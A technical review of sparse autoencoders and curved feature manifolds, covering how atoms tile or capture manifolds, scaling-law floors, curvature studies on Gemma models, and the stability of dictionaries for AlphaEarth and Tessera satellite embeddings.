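If a manifold's geometry is spread over many atoms, one remedy is to identify the group of atoms afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues do this by looking at which atoms are active together and which exclude one another. The atoms' directions are a poor guide, because atoms that capture a plane may be perpendicular, and atoms for opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions.

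They record each atom as s_i = 1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and fit a pairwise Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnetic spins:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Bigr)$$

The term h_i accounts for how often atom i is active. The coupling J_ij measures the direct link between atoms i and j, and in this model it is zero exactly when the two are independent given all the other atoms. Two atoms that are active together only because both depend on a third would have zero coupling.

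The procedure then groups atoms with strong couplings, whether positive or negative. Negative couplings matter because atoms on the same circle, such as those for January and July, may never be active together. Finally, the procedure applies PCA to each group's codes and looks for a sharp drop in variance, a sign that the group has a low-dimensional shape.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on atoms for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one atom is active given that another is) separated the three concepts more clearly than the other measures, which included the similarity of the atoms' directions and the ordinary correlation of their activations. The comparison used only three atoms per concept, so it is weak evidence for ranking the measures.

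When applied to a full SAE, the procedure recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without being given these concepts in advance. It also found a group that the researchers had not looked for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

Mutual exclusion is hard to detect for rare atoms. Two unrelated atoms that are each active on 0.1% of inputs should coincide about once in a million inputs, so their failure to coincide becomes informative only after several million. Dilution makes detection harder still because it mixes positive and negative couplings within a group. Bhalla and colleagues call the regrouping a workaround, and Goodfire is developing SAE designs meant to find manifolds directly. Block-sparse methods, a related approach, build the groups into the dictionary from the start.

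### Unstable atoms and brittle steering

Different SAEs learn different atoms from the same model partly because any choice of axes within a plane will do. Bhalla and colleagues argue that tiling is another reason, since a curve can be cut into patches in many ways. They compared several SAEs and found that the atoms' directions matched poorly, but that the codes matched strongly when compared only on inputs from one manifold. This supports their view that the shape is more stable than the atoms, though SAEs that reconstruct the same points well should agree on the shape to some extent anyway. Unstable atoms are not evidence of curvature, because the atoms that represent a flat plane can vary too.

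A shattered circle illustrates their explanation of brittle steering. Suppose someone tries to move a date to mid-March by adding the mid-March atom with a weight of 1. If the date starts at mid-June, the result points to the end of April and has length 1.41, well off the circle. If it starts at mid-September, the two vectors cancel and leave no date. Switching off the September atom at the same time would give mid-March exactly. Steering along the manifold therefore requires changing several atoms together.

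Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations step by step between the averages for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the probabilities of the corresponding words changed smoothly. This shows that the manifolds affect the model's output, but the experiment used principal components instead of SAE atoms, so it does not test whether tiling is why single atoms fail. Arad and colleagues found that some single atoms steer well, so tiling cannot be a problem for every concept.

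A global dictionary can therefore still reconstruct a curved manifold with more atoms, but a single atom may no longer have a clear meaning on its own. In capture, an atom is one axis of a shared space and may mean little without the other axes. In shattering, an atom has a fixed but narrow meaning, such as "mid-March". In dilution, an atom may respond to several stretches of a manifold, like the atom for years that end in the same digit. Labelling atoms or steering with them therefore requires knowing which ones belong together.

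### When one manifold takes most of the atoms

Since a shattered manifold can always be split into finer patches, a larger SAE might use its extra atoms for this instead of learning new concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath examine this risk in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* and find that extra atoms on a circle slightly lower the training loss.

The sparsity penalty on the sum of the weights favours more atoms, even though four can rebuild the circle exactly. With four atoms on perpendicular axes, a point on the circle has weights |cos t| and |sin t|, which add up to 1.27 on average. With many atoms spread around the circle, a single atom with a weight close to 1 can nearly rebuild each point.

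Michaud and colleagues treat training as a choice of how many atoms n_i to spend on each feature i, which may be a single direction or a whole manifold. With N atoms in total, the SAE minimises

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i=N$$

Here p_i is how often feature i occurs and L_i(n_i) is the loss that remains on it. They assume that frequency falls with rank as i^(−(1+α)) and that the loss on each feature falls as n^(−β). A small β means that extra atoms keep helping a little for a long time. The best allocation gives feature i a number of atoms proportional to p_i^(1/(1+β)), with two possible outcomes:

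- If α < β, the number of features that the SAE discovers grows in proportion to N.
- If β < α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of atoms that find new features falls towards zero.

A single manifold can cause the second outcome. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold with β far below α and all the others were single directions, an SAE with 100 million atoms discovered only 3 million features and used the other 97 million atoms on the manifold.

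Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, because neither exponent is known. They measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions. One speculative estimate, based on how fast language models improve with size, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34. That would make α larger than the measured β, which is the problematic case.

Their other estimate comes from Gemma Scope, Google's public SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, where atom frequency falls with rank at exponents of 0.57 to 0.74. They interpret this as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. In their model, however, the frequency exponent is 1 + α, so these figures would make α negative and suggest the harmless case. Atom frequencies may also differ from those of the underlying features, so neither interpretation is conclusive.

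The best evidence against runaway tiling comes from varying the length of the vectors. When the points lay at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the origin instead of on a hollow sphere, the loss stopped improving at about two atoms per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, like the four atoms for the circle. This is probably because an SAE can use a threshold to make an atom respond only to a narrow patch, but a threshold that suits one length is wrong for another. If real concepts vary in strength as well as in value, their manifolds may use few atoms.

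Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope by checking whether atoms had close neighbours, and found that most did not. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 atoms had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, but in the one SAE they inspected, those neighbours were never active. The check can miss coarse tiling, because adjacent atoms spaced evenly around a circle reach a cosine of 0.97 only when there are at least 26 of them. With eight atoms, the cosine is 0.71. The result is therefore evidence against thousands of atoms tiling one simple curve, but it is compatible with the moderate redundancy that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama.

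AlphaEarth's pixel vectors all have length 1, so they lie on a hollow sphere, like the ones on which extra atoms kept helping. That alone does not put an AlphaEarth SAE at risk of the same behavior, because one component of a vector, such as its vegetation content, can vary in strength while the total length stays fixed. Counting the distinct features an SAE finds as its dictionary grows would be a better guide than counting its atoms.

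## Whether curvature limits reconstruction

A large enough dictionary can approximate a curved surface as closely as we like, but each further improvement takes many more atoms. SAEs also improve more and more slowly as they grow. Curvature is one possible reason, but rare concepts, noise and incomplete training could also slow this improvement.

### Why extra atoms help slowly

A few atoms span a flat piece of space. If that piece touches a surface of curvature κ at some point, then at a small distance s from the point the gap between them is roughly

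$$\text{gap}\approx\frac{\kappa s^2}{2}$$

This gap is the source of Allard and colleagues' bounds, in which the error with n pieces shrinks as n^(−2/d) on a d-dimensional surface. The squared error, which most SAE papers report, therefore shrinks as n^(−4/d). Doubling n reduces it by 94% on a curve, by 24% on a ten-dimensional surface and by 13% on a 20-dimensional one. *Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats* (Canas, Poggio and Rosasco, 2012) proves reconstruction bounds for approximating a manifold by single points and by flat pieces.

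In this account, the error goes to zero as n grows, and the dimension determines how fast. Curvature multiplies the error without changing that rate.

### The scaling law

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and found that, for a fixed number of active atoms, the error follows

$$L = A\,n^{-\alpha} + B$$

Here L is the reconstruction error and n is the number of atoms. A sets the size of the error that more atoms can remove, the exponent α determines how fast that error shrinks, and B is the floor, the error that remains in the formula however large n becomes.

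For 50 active atoms, Gao and colleagues' fitted constants give an exponent α of 0.18 and an error floor B of about 0.19, where always predicting the mean activation would give an error of 1. Going from 1 million to 16 million atoms lowers the predicted error only from 0.33 to 0.27, and most of what remains is the floor. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-atom SAE, GPT-4's language-modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

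Gao and colleagues added B because it made the fit much better. They say it was not clear at first why B should be above zero, but suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise. Zaher and colleagues describe a test in which SAEs trained on pure Gaussian noise improved with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small. At an exponent of 0.04, halving the error takes about 34 million times as many atoms, so the error looks constant over any practical range.

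A fitted B describes error that hardly falls over the widths tested. It cannot be a true limit for an ideal SAE, because Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active atom per vector could have an atom for every direction and so reconstruct everything perfectly. This holds for curved data too.

The power law is not enough to identify its cause either. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* shows that the error can follow a power law even when every concept is a single direction and nothing is curved. If the SAE learns the most common concepts first, a power law in concept frequency will produce one in the error.

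### Comparing layers

If curvature does slow SAEs down, they should improve more slowly at layers where the activations are more curved. Zaher and colleagues tested this in *The Geometric Wall* with 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, which cover all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. They summarised each layer's geometry with four numbers:

- intrinsic dimension, estimated with TwoNN;
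- multi-scale curvature, the growth in the share of variance outside the tangent space as neighbourhoods widen;
- tangent variation, the average squared sine between neighbouring tangent spaces;
- heterogeneity, the spread of local dimension within a neighbourhood.

Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, too few to fit the floor, B, so Zaher and colleagues fitted the law without it at every layer and checked whether geometry predicts the exponent at 50 active atoms. Multi-scale curvature alone predicted the exponent of a left-out layer with an R² of 0.869 in the 9B model and 0.976 in the 2B model. More curved layers had lower exponents. A formula fitted to the 2B model also predicted the 9B model's exponents with an R² of 0.92.

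Leaving out one layer at a time is an easy test, because adjacent layers have almost the same exponent. Zaher and colleagues therefore also held out blocks of adjacent layers, dropped the layers bordering each block from the training data, and compared predictions from geometry with those from curves that use only a layer's depth.

| Predictor of the exponent | R² on held-out blocks, 2B | R² on held-out blocks, 9B |
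|---|---|---|
| Curvature and dimension | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Curvature alone | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Dimension alone | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Best curve in depth alone | −0.29 | 0.18 |

A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. Geometry clearly outperforms the depth curves, but they are a weak baseline because polynomials and splines often make large errors outside the range they were fitted to. Within that range, a spline in depth explained 99% of the variation in both models, and geometry could not predict the rest. Each model therefore provides little more than one smooth curve to match against another, and other properties that rise and fall with depth in the same way might predict the exponent equally well.

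Noise is a plausible example. It can raise the multi-scale curvature of flat data, and Gao and colleagues suspect it causes the floor. A noisier layer could look more curved and have worse SAEs for that reason alone.

The low exponents at curved layers may also come mostly from the floor. Fitting a curve without the floor term B to data that level off makes the whole curve look shallow. At three layers of the 2B model, where there were enough sizes to fit B, the exponent fitted without B fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose, while the exponent fitted with B stayed between 0.38 and 0.40. Zaher and colleagues therefore conclude that curvature predicts the exponent largely through the floor.

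They could fit floors at only six layers, three per model. In both models, ranking the layers by floor gave the same order as ranking them by curvature or dimension. If the two models were independent, this would happen by chance about one time in 36, but they belong to the same family and their geometry changes with depth in similar ways.

Two problems with the data could also distort the floors. First, the largest SAEs, with about a million atoms, received only about a quarter of the training that Gao and colleagues' results suggest they need, which would make the curves level off too early. Second, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces a problem with the error score to a few coordinates with extremely large values. These can put most of the variance along PC1, which SAEs rebuild almost perfectly. If PC1 holds a share w of the variance, the usual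 score understates the error in all other directions by a factor of 1/(1 − w). At the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, w is 0.78 and 0.70, so the factors are about 4.5 and 3.3.

A constant factor changes the floor but not the exponent. Two layers with identical geometry could therefore have different floors if PC1 holds a different share of the variance in each. Zaher and colleagues exclude the 5% of tokens with the highest errors and the 5% with the lowest, which probably reduces this effect.

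### Separating curvature from dimension

In the Gemma models, the four measures are strongly correlated, and two of them, curvature and tangent variation, have a correlation of 0.98. To vary curvature and dimension separately, Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. Each starts as a flat sheet with 4 to 16 dimensions, and a sum of 256 random waves then bends it:

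$$x(z)=Uz+\frac{a}{\sqrt{256}}\sum_{j=1}^{256} v_j\cos(w_j\cdot z+\phi_j)$$

The matrix U places the sheet in the larger space, the v_j are random directions, and the w_j and φ_j set the shape of the waves. The amplitude a determines the curvature, and the 13 control manifolds with a = 0 are exactly flat. SAEs with 256 to 4,096 atoms, 32 of them active at a time, were trained on each manifold.

| Share of variance explained | Dimension alone | Curvature alone |
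|---|---|---|
| Rate of improvement with more atoms | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Error at 4,096 atoms | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The SAEs reconstructed the flat controls almost perfectly, with errors below 0.00002. This was expected, since 32 active atoms are more than enough to span a flat sheet of at most 16 dimensions. The experiment is good evidence that curvature can raise an SAE's error when the dimension and training procedure stay the same.

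In the simple theory of flat pieces, dimension sets how fast the error falls and curvature raises the error at any given dictionary size, but the error still eventually vanishes. Observing these effects is therefore not evidence of a permanent floor. Zaher and colleagues do not treat the error at 4,096 atoms as the infinite-width limit, and they leave open whether the wall persists at that limit in real models.

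In an appendix, however, they argue that curvature leaves some error even with infinitely many atoms, if too few can be active at once. A curved d-dimensional surface can bend into as many as d(d + 1)/2 directions outside its tangent space, so by their argument a code needs

$$k\ \ge\ d+\frac{d(d+1)}{2}$$

active atoms to avoid the problem. The table uses only manifolds with at least seven dimensions because 32 atoms meet this condition for smaller ones. At the six Gemma layers with fitted floors, where the estimated dimension is about 15 to 26, the condition asks for between 135 and 377 active atoms.

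As atoms become dense on the surface, the flat pieces shrink, and so does the gap between them and the surface. Maggioni and colleagues likewise show that multiscale dictionaries can reach any accuracy with at most d + 1 active atoms, where d is the surface's dimension, given enough atoms and data. The argument that curvature sets a permanent minimum on reconstruction error seems to treat the size of the flat pieces as fixed.

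The condition is also not always necessary at finite width. The ten circles of the previous section form a ten-dimensional surface that is curved everywhere, so the formula requires 65 active atoms. Yet a dictionary of 40 atoms reconstructs the surface exactly with at most 20 active, because each circle bends only within its own plane. The artificial manifolds are much harder to reconstruct because their waves bend them in 256 random directions. If real activations are sums of simple shapes, as Bhalla and colleagues propose, curvature may limit reconstruction much less than it does in this experiment. In AlphaEarth's 64-dimensional space, curvature cannot force any error once a code can use 64 suitable atoms.

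### The error that remains as dictionaries grow

Another way to study the floor is to look at what SAEs fail to rebuild. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split the error of an SAE on an activation x into two parts:

$$x-\hat x = Mx + r(x)$$

The matrix M is the linear map that best predicts the error from the activation x. Mx is the linear error, and the remainder r(x) is the nonlinear error. If the SAE lacks an atom for some concept, a linear map can often predict the part missing from the reconstruction, so concepts the SAE has not learned should mostly contribute linear error.

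At the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the linear error shrank as the SAEs grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant for a given number of active atoms. The nonlinear error is not constant in general, because it fell somewhat with SAE size at four other layers, although there were fewer SAEs to compare there.

Other tests suggest that the nonlinear part of the error differs in kind from the linear part. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part. The SAEs left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear part and 54% for the linear part, and the atoms from the nonlinear part were slightly harder to interpret. Both parts still harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

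Curvature could produce the nonlinear part of the error. Suppose eight atoms cover a circle, with one active at a time. The error rises and falls eight times around the circle, and a linear function of the two coordinates can capture very little of that pattern, so approximating a curve in patches produces mostly nonlinear error. But finer patches would reduce this error, and the measured error stayed constant in larger SAEs. Curvature could still be responsible if the surfaces have so many dimensions that extra atoms barely help, or if the larger SAEs use their extra atoms elsewhere. A fixed amount of unstructured noise would explain the constant error more simply.

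The encoder's one-step choice of atoms is probably not the main cause of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that picks atoms one by one. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error.

Later work shows that training accounts for part of the total error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The clinical SAEs had a smaller error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear, as one would expect if they had learned concepts that the general-purpose ones lacked. Delisle and Tan first trained SAEs on unmodified activations, which left 12–33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. They then removed PC1 from the activations before training and added it back afterwards. This lowered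 the error outside PC1 by 34% in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

High dimension can also cause reconstruction error, even on flat data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves this for an idealised SAE whose atoms span the right subspace. Under a fixed sparsity penalty, the SAE recovers exponentially less of a component as the component's dimension grows. A signal spread over many directions has only a small amount in each, and coding these small amounts would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error.

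### Error within a single layer

Zaher and colleagues compare whole layers, so their results do not show whether an SAE makes larger errors in the parts of a layer where the tangent space turns faster. This within-layer question is closer to the one AlphaEarth raises, and there appears to be no published test of it. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) links an SAE's error to how well separated local representations are, rather than to curvature.

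The closest evidence is that SAEs of every size struggle to reconstruct some tokens. Engels and colleagues found that a small SAE's errors on individual tokens predict a larger SAE's errors well. At most layers, a linear probe on the activation also explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the squared size of the error, much more than the token's identity or the activation's length did. The difficulty therefore depends on where an activation lies. Sharp curvature in some regions could cause this, but so could regions where many rare concepts occur together.

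A direct test would measure tangent rotation around each token and compare it with the SAE's error there. The main difficulty is that sparsely populated regions would probably have high values for both even if the surface were flat, because their nearest neighbours are far apart, which makes tangent estimates less local, and because the SAE was trained on few examples from them. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends testing one suspected cause at a time while matching the others. Here that would mean comparing tokens with equally distant neighbours and similar numbers of active atoms to see whether those in more curved regions still have larger errors.

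## Stability across years and transfer across continents

A dictionary built on one year of satellite data is useful the next year only if its directions keep their meaning. AlphaEarth's weights are frozen, so when its vectors for a field differ between 2018 and 2023, the difference comes from the satellite data. During training, a model's weights change, so a direction that tracked a concept may stop doing so. A finished language model has fixed weights, but each new word of a text adds context, which can change how the model's activations vary. "Stable over time" can refer to any of these situations, and stability in one does not imply stability in the others.

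### Why matching spectra are not enough

The spectrum of a dataset is the list of variances along its principal components, sorted by size. Data from two years can have the same spectrum even if their components point in different directions. If a rotation Q turns every vector x into Qx, the covariance matrix changes from C to QCQᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues. Rotating the four points of the PCA example by 90 degrees leaves the variances at 4.5 and 0.5 and the participation ratio at 1.22, but it moves PC1 from the rising diagonal to the falling one. Nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension also stay the same, because a rotation preserves all distances.

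Principal angles between the leading components of the two years would reveal this rotation, but they would miss a reversal. Suppose each of the four points moves to its negative, so that the places at (2, 1) and (−2, −1) swap positions. The cloud looks the same and every principal angle is zero. But if the rising diagonal stood for rainfall in the first year, the wettest places now have the lowest values along it. To show that labels carry over, researchers have to compare the directions with measurements of the land in both years.

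### AlphaEarth from 2017 to 2023

Rahman and colleagues repeated their global PCA for each of the seven years. The participation ratio was 12.9 ± 0.12, and the yearly spectra were almost identical. Estimates of local dimension from 100,000 points per year were also stable, although the paper gives no yearly figures. The methods section describes calculating principal angles between years, but the results do not include any.

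The participation ratio of all the years together offers an indirect check. Suppose that every year has the same total variance T, the same participation ratio and nearly the same average vector. If C_i is the covariance matrix for year i, then

$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{pooled}}}=\frac{1}{7}\cdot\frac{1}{PR_{\text{year}}}+\frac{6}{7}\,s,\qquad s=\text{average of }\frac{\mathrm{tr}(C_iC_j)}{T^2}\text{ over pairs of different years}$$

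The overlap s is largest when the axes of different years coincide, and it is about 1/64 when they are unrelated. Unrelated axes would raise the pooled ratio to about 41. The measured value is 13.3, so the leading axes must nearly coincide from year to year. Weaker axes could still rotate between years, because the first two components account for about 59% of the sum of squares that the ratio depends on.

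Rahman's earlier work on the dimension dictionary also provides direct evidence about meaning. It found that the relationships between coordinates and environmental variables had a mean correlation of 0.963 between years. A coordinate that reversed its meaning would have lowered this figure. However, the mean could be high even if a few coordinates were unstable, and some of the variables, such as elevation, hardly change from one year to the next.

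*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* tested whether a classifier trained in one year works in another. Its researchers trained a random forest to recognise cultivated land in Maine from the 2023 vectors, then applied it unchanged to held-out patches from every year between 2018 and 2023. Accuracy ranged from 92.5% in 2019 to 93.8% in the best year. A forest trained on 2019's own vectors reached 93.4% for that year. Cloud cover did not explain the 2019 dip, since 2018 had the fewest clear images over the full year and was among the best years for classification.

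Using a random forest makes this a fairly demanding test, because each branch compares one raw coordinate with a threshold, and the forest would fail if the coordinates swapped meanings between years. Labelling everything uncultivated would score about 80% on plain accuracy but only 50% on balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight. The forest's balanced accuracy stayed between about 86% and 92% for every combination of training and test year.

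### Stability or slowness?

Most land changes little from year to year. A model that gave each place the same vector every year would have perfectly stable spectra and coordinates, but it would be useless for detecting change. The cropland researchers cite a benchmark that found AlphaEarth had limited sensitivity to time, and suggest that this same property may help their classifier transfer.

Young and Keshav compared AlphaEarth with Tessera on the same events and found that AlphaEarth responds more slowly in some cases. Across 240 very large fires in the western United States, Tessera's fire atoms responded most strongly in the first growing season after the fire in 216 cases, and AlphaEarth's in 84. Most of AlphaEarth's other responses peaked two to four years later. Small fires in the Southeast, where the undergrowth recovers quickly, were barely visible in AlphaEarth's raw vectors. The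 contrast between burned and unburned land was 1.09 times its largest value before the fire, compared with 1.56 times in Tessera. AlphaEarth was better at distinguishing corn from soy, so it does not simply contain less information than Tessera.

Young and Keshav suggest that the difference comes from training. Tessera is trained to produce the same vector from different random subsets of one year's images, so the vector has to describe that year. AlphaEarth treats each location as a continuous function of time, so a yearly vector may also include information from neighbouring times. This is still a hypothesis, because there are only two models to compare. The delay is also not universal. For 94% of the Canadian fires in the same study, AlphaEarth atoms gave the correct date, which was the year after the fire.

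AlphaEarth also preserves timing within a year poorly. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* reports that, in Moroccan farmland, models using the whole vector recovered yearly averages well but explained only 15–23% of the variance in when the vegetation or radar signal peaked.

In *Forecasting Earth Surface Change in Embedding Space*, Li, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) describe the temporal continuity of Earth embeddings as largely unexplored. They trained a model to predict future embeddings from past ones. Its predictions had a cosine distance of 0.10 from the true embeddings, compared with 0.20 for forecasts of the satellite signal. Changes in the embeddings are therefore partly predictable, but a forecast can be accurate even if individual directions change meaning.

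### Atoms that track fires and crops

The strongest evidence for stable meanings comes from Young and Keshav's sparse dictionaries. Their standard dictionary for Tessera has 1,024 atoms, with at most 16 active per pixel, and the one for AlphaEarth has 512, with at most 8 active. They trained the dictionaries on embeddings alone, without maps of fires or crops.

They then looked for families, which are groups of atoms that respond to a particular kind of event. For each atom and year, they subtracted the mean activation over unaffected pixels from the mean over affected pixels in the same map tile. They added an atom to the family if this contrast was large in the year when the event should first be visible, small in every earlier year, and less than half its original size from the third year onwards. They tested the fixed family on other events and counted an event as correctly dated if the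 family's average contrast peaked in the expected year or, in most settings, in either of two expected years.

The families correctly dated 85% of the held-out disturbances. In a long dictionary, some atoms will peak in the right year by luck, so Young and Keshav also scored 200 random sets of atoms for each setting. Each set had as many atoms as the family and came from the same dictionary.

| Setting | Embeddings | Held-out cases | Dated correctly | Random sets (median) |
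|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, boreal Canada | AlphaEarth | 309 | 94% | 20% |
| Forest clearing, Amazon | AlphaEarth | 546 | 92% | 32% |
| Fire, south-eastern Australia | AlphaEarth | 274 | 62% | 37% |
| Fire, western United States | Tessera | 207 | 89% | 14% |
| Timber harvest, Europe | Tessera | 826 | 83% | 30% |
| Forest loss, East Asia | Tessera | 317 | 98% | 46% |
| Landslides, Italy and China | Tessera | 71 | 100% | 37% |

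Only the three AlphaEarth rows give direct evidence about the space that Rahman and colleagues studied. The other 13 settings, including all those for crops, use Tessera. The pooled success rate for the three AlphaEarth settings is also about 85%.

The Canadian and Amazon results are good evidence that some AlphaEarth directions keep their meaning across years, because Young and Keshav chose both families using events from 2018 and tested them on later ones. The Australian result is weaker, because its 62% lies just inside the range covering 95% of the random sets (20–64%). It also hardly tests stability across years, since almost all the fires belong to one fire season.

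On the Iowa tile, Tessera's corn and soy atoms follow the crop rather than the place, which they could not do if the embedding stayed the same from year to year. The corn atom had an F1 score of 0.856 in 2020 and 0.857 in 2021. (F1 combines the share of flagged pixels that are corn with the share of corn pixels that are flagged, and its maximum is 1.) Farmers in the region often alternate corn and soy. On pixels that switched from corn to soy between the two years, the share with an active corn atom fell from 82% to 5%, and the share with an active soy atom rose from 5% to 83%. Both shares hardly changed on pixels that stayed corn.

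One atom was the best single atom for corn on 99 of 100 tiles across the Corn Belt, and another was the best for soy on 96. With one threshold, set on the Iowa tile and used everywhere, the best raw coordinate did nearly as well as the atom for corn, with a median F1 of 0.90 compared with 0.91. The gap was wider for soy, at 0.87 compared with 0.92. So even a raw coordinate can keep a usable meaning over a large farming region, although its opposite end may represent something unrelated.

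### Transfer to new regions

No single dictionary served all of these settings, but some of Young and Keshav's regional dictionaries cover large areas. One covers forest disturbances across Europe, and another covers farmland across the United States. But for a test on crop rotation in the Corn Belt, Young and Keshav trained a separate dictionary for each tile.

They also tested three families in regions absent from the dictionary's training data. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the family responds more strongly to a random pixel with the property than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A winter wheat family from the southern US Plains scored 0.80 both there and in France, Germany, Poland and Hungary. A rice family scored 0.95 in Arkansas and 0.96 in California's Sacramento Valley. A fire family fell from 0.85 in California to 0.69 in Europe. All three families use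 Tessera, so there is no comparable result for AlphaEarth.

The wheat result is striking because the embeddings differ a lot between the continents. On a normalised scale, the average vector for European wheat is closer to the average for other European cropland (a distance of 0.69) than to the average for US wheat (0.97). The embeddings of wheat fields on the two continents are 3.8 standard deviations apart along the direction that separates them most, but they nearly coincide along the wheat family's axis. A neighbourhood can therefore shift a long way in the embedding space without changing what a particular direction means.

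Wheat and rice were favourable choices because farmers in both regions grow each crop in similar ways and on similar calendars. An AUC of 0.80 also means that one comparison in five is wrong. AUC measures only ranking, so the best threshold could still differ between continents. The fire family partly failed. It responded more to European fires than to harvests or storm damage, but it beat 95% of the random sets of atoms on only 38% of the fires. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* cites a similar pattern for AlphaEarth, in which classifiers of irrigated cropland in China and the United States transferred well between years but less well between regions.

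Young and Keshav trained the study's closest thing to a global dictionary on Tessera vectors from mining sites in nine world regions. A family of 23 atoms identified mining land accurately enough to pass at 82% of held-out sites, compared with 7% for a typical random family. A family chosen in four of the regions also worked in the other five. But the dictionary was trained only on areas around mines, so these results do not show that one dictionary could serve every landscape.

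### Families and single atoms

The meanings that remain stable belong mostly to families of atoms rather than individual atoms. Young and Keshav trained the dictionary for a 2021 Californian fire five times with different random starting points. The resulting fire families contained 25 to 38 atoms and correctly dated 84–92% of western US fires. Individual atoms matched poorly between runs, with a median best cosine of 0.63, for the reasons given earlier. Each family's average direction was much more stable, with cosines of 0.93 to 0.96.

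Averaging accounts for some of that stability. The average of dozens of atoms can be close to a component they share only weakly, and that component may have nothing to do with fire. Comparing the average directions of random sets of atoms between runs would show how much agreement to expect without any shared meaning.

A separate experiment is better evidence that the family carries the fire information. Young and Keshav trained a linear probe to find burned pixels, then subtracted the contribution of the family's 32 atoms from the embeddings. The probe's accuracy fell by 19 percentage points. Subtracting random sets of 32 atoms had almost no effect, and removing the fire atoms did not noticeably harm probes for slope direction or tree cover.

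A family's meaning can be stable but broader than its name. The families for storm damage, bark-beetle damage and timber harvest share most of their atoms, because all three events remove the tree canopy. Even the atoms unique to the storm or harvest family responded about equally to storms and harvests. "Sudden loss of canopy" would be a more accurate label for these atoms than "harvest", and a user who trusted the narrower label would mistake a storm for logging.

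These results show that some labels can hold across an embedding space whose local geometry varies, but not that one dictionary describes all the local variation. Young and Keshav's dictionaries typically explained about 90% of the variance in held-out embeddings, but much of that variance may be between neighbourhoods. If only 10% of a region's variance lay within neighbourhoods, a dictionary could miss all of it and still explain 90% of the total. Subtracting each neighbourhood's mean before measuring the error would show how well the dictionary describes the variation within neighbourhoods.

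### When training changes the model

*Less is More* uses TwoNN to estimate the dimension of small neighbourhoods in the embeddings of RoBERTa, a language model, before and after fine-tuning on a collection of dialogues. The estimated dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations on held-out dialogues from the same collection, but changed by about 0.1 on Wikipedia and Reddit text. Fine-tuning can therefore alter the local geometry for one kind of text while leaving the dimension for others almost the same.

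Whether the local dimension rises or falls during training can also indicate how well a model is learning. The researchers trained small models to add numbers modulo 197, a task on which models sometimes memorise the training examples long before they learn the general rule. When a model began to solve new sums, the local dimension on its training examples started to fall. In runs with too few examples for the model to learn the rule, the dimension rose and then stayed mostly flat. In a model trained to classify emotions in dialogue, the average dimension dropped from 9.94 to about 7.25 after one pass through the training data, then rose to about 8 as the model began to overfit.

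These changes are in the number of local directions, and they don't show which directions the model uses. The tangent spaces on Wikipedia text could have rotated completely while their dimension stayed stable. Researchers could test this directly because the original and fine-tuned models have the same architecture and assign a vector to the same words in the same texts. They could match the neighbourhoods word by word and measure the principal angles between their tangent spaces. They could also check whether an SAE trained on the original model still reconstructs the new activations and whether its labels still hold. A dictionary made before fine-tuning needs checking again for each fine-tuned model, particularly on text like the fine-tuning data.

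### How statistics change along a text

A model's weights stay fixed as it processes a text, but its activations change systematically. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations taken at the same position in many texts. The dimension rose steadily with position in both language models they studied, but stayed nearly constant in artificial data they built to have the same statistics at every position. The rise makes sense because an activation late in a text can depend on many more combinations of earlier words.

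Lubana and colleagues also measured how much of an activation lies in the space spanned by the activations before it. With 500 tokens of context, the share reached 80%. By chance, the share would be about 22% for a random vector and 500 unrelated ones in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B.

A standard SAE ignores this structure. Its training objective sums a separate error for each token, so token order makes no difference. In statistical terms, according to Lubana and colleagues, the objective treats the codes at different positions as independent draws from one distribution. In particular, it assumes that the number of active atoms needed does not depend on position.

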